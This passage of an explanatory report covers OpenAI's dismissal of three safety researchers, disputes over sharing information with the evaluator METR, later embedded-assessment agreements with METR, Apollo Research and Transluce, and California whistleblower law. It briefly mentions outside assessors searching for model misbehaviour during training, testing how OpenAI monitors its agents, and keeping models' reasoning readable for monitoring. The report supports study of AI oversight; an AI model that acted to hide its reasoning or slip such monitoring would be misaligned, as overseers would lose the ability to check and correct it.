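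In September Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12.

### The dismissals

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), published the next day, cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization. A week later the three posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied publicly on October 9.

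OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or to speaking out. It did not say what the information was, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

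Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different situations:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work "in real time", and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak said OpenAI gave his way of communicating with METR as the reason for firing him, according to ABC News. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.
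- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He had discussed this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

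On this account, Wang's case did not involve an outside organization, and only Korbak's is known to have involved METR, so saying that OpenAI fired three people for talking to METR is too simple. Balesni himself gave a broader explanation, writing that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests".

Neither side has published the evidence needed to judge this, including which information OpenAI believes each of them mishandled, who received it, and what the policies said at the time. The three deny leaking material to *The Information*, a technology news site, for an article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They say a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board rests on a mistaken assumption, and that OpenAI never raised it with them. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for limiting the speed of AI development, but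 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used it, so support for pacing alone can't explain why the company picked these three.

OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't reveal without exposing the same information again. Still, employees read in its statement that three colleagues broke "clear policies", and in the letter that the policies were unclear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career at OpenAI, everyone there was "left guessing where the line is". They also said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which is hard to verify from outside because frightened employees would not say so publicly.

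OpenAI had said similarly little in 2024, when it fired two researchers for alleged leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on safety. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two were accused of leaking.

### Whether METR kept its access

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR, but the work continued. In October METR published a critical review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

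*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two assessments that OpenAI planned with METR. In the first, METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR could examine versions of the model saved during training, set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The second, still a preliminary agreement, would test OpenAI's monitoring again.

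This is substantial access, but not what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, may request redactions, and has barred it from publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI. The public may most need to know about those models, since they can be the most capable. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

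Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, under terms that deal with the problem Korbak's case exposed. The staff may talk freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

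The three researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organizations. Apollo's agreement does so, and an employee on the list is safer than Korbak was. But if an assessor must first tell OpenAI, employees are unlikely to warn the assessor about a problem that managers would prefer to ignore.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a related complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

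Anthropic had gone further by then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

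### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI companies to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR is none of these, so the Act probably would not protect an employee for reporting a catastrophic danger to METR, even with proof.

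The law would also be awkward for Korbak to use. Whistleblowers typically reveal something their employer wants hidden, but Korbak maintains that OpenAI had assigned him to share information with METR. His dispute is about how much he was allowed to share. A safe harbor for outside researchers would not settle that either, because he was an employee.

### The comparison with Dan Geer

Geer lost his job at @stake after publicly criticizing Microsoft, an @stake client. Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked for OpenAI, the company being evaluated, rather than for METR, the evaluator, and their public letter criticizing OpenAI came after it had fired them. A closer match would be a METR researcher losing his job for offending OpenAI, but no such case is publicly known. METR has less reason than @stake had to dismiss such a researcher because it doesn't rely on fees from OpenAI, though it needs OpenAI's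 permission to do much of its work.

The accusations also differed. An unnamed @stake official complained about Geer's lack of respect for clients, but nobody accused him of revealing a secret. OpenAI accused its researchers of mishandling sensitive information, which is a better reason to dismiss someone if it is true. But outsiders would find that much harder to check than the case against Geer, because anyone could read his report and decide whether he deserved to lose his job over it.

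Geer soon had plenty of offers, and the three researchers probably have good prospects too. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after OpenAI fired him. Returning to the same work may be harder for the three than it was for Geer, who could study Windows at any employer, because they can study unreleased OpenAI models only on OpenAI's terms. If one of them joined Transluce, for example, OpenAI could cite confidentiality to reject that person as an embedded assessor.
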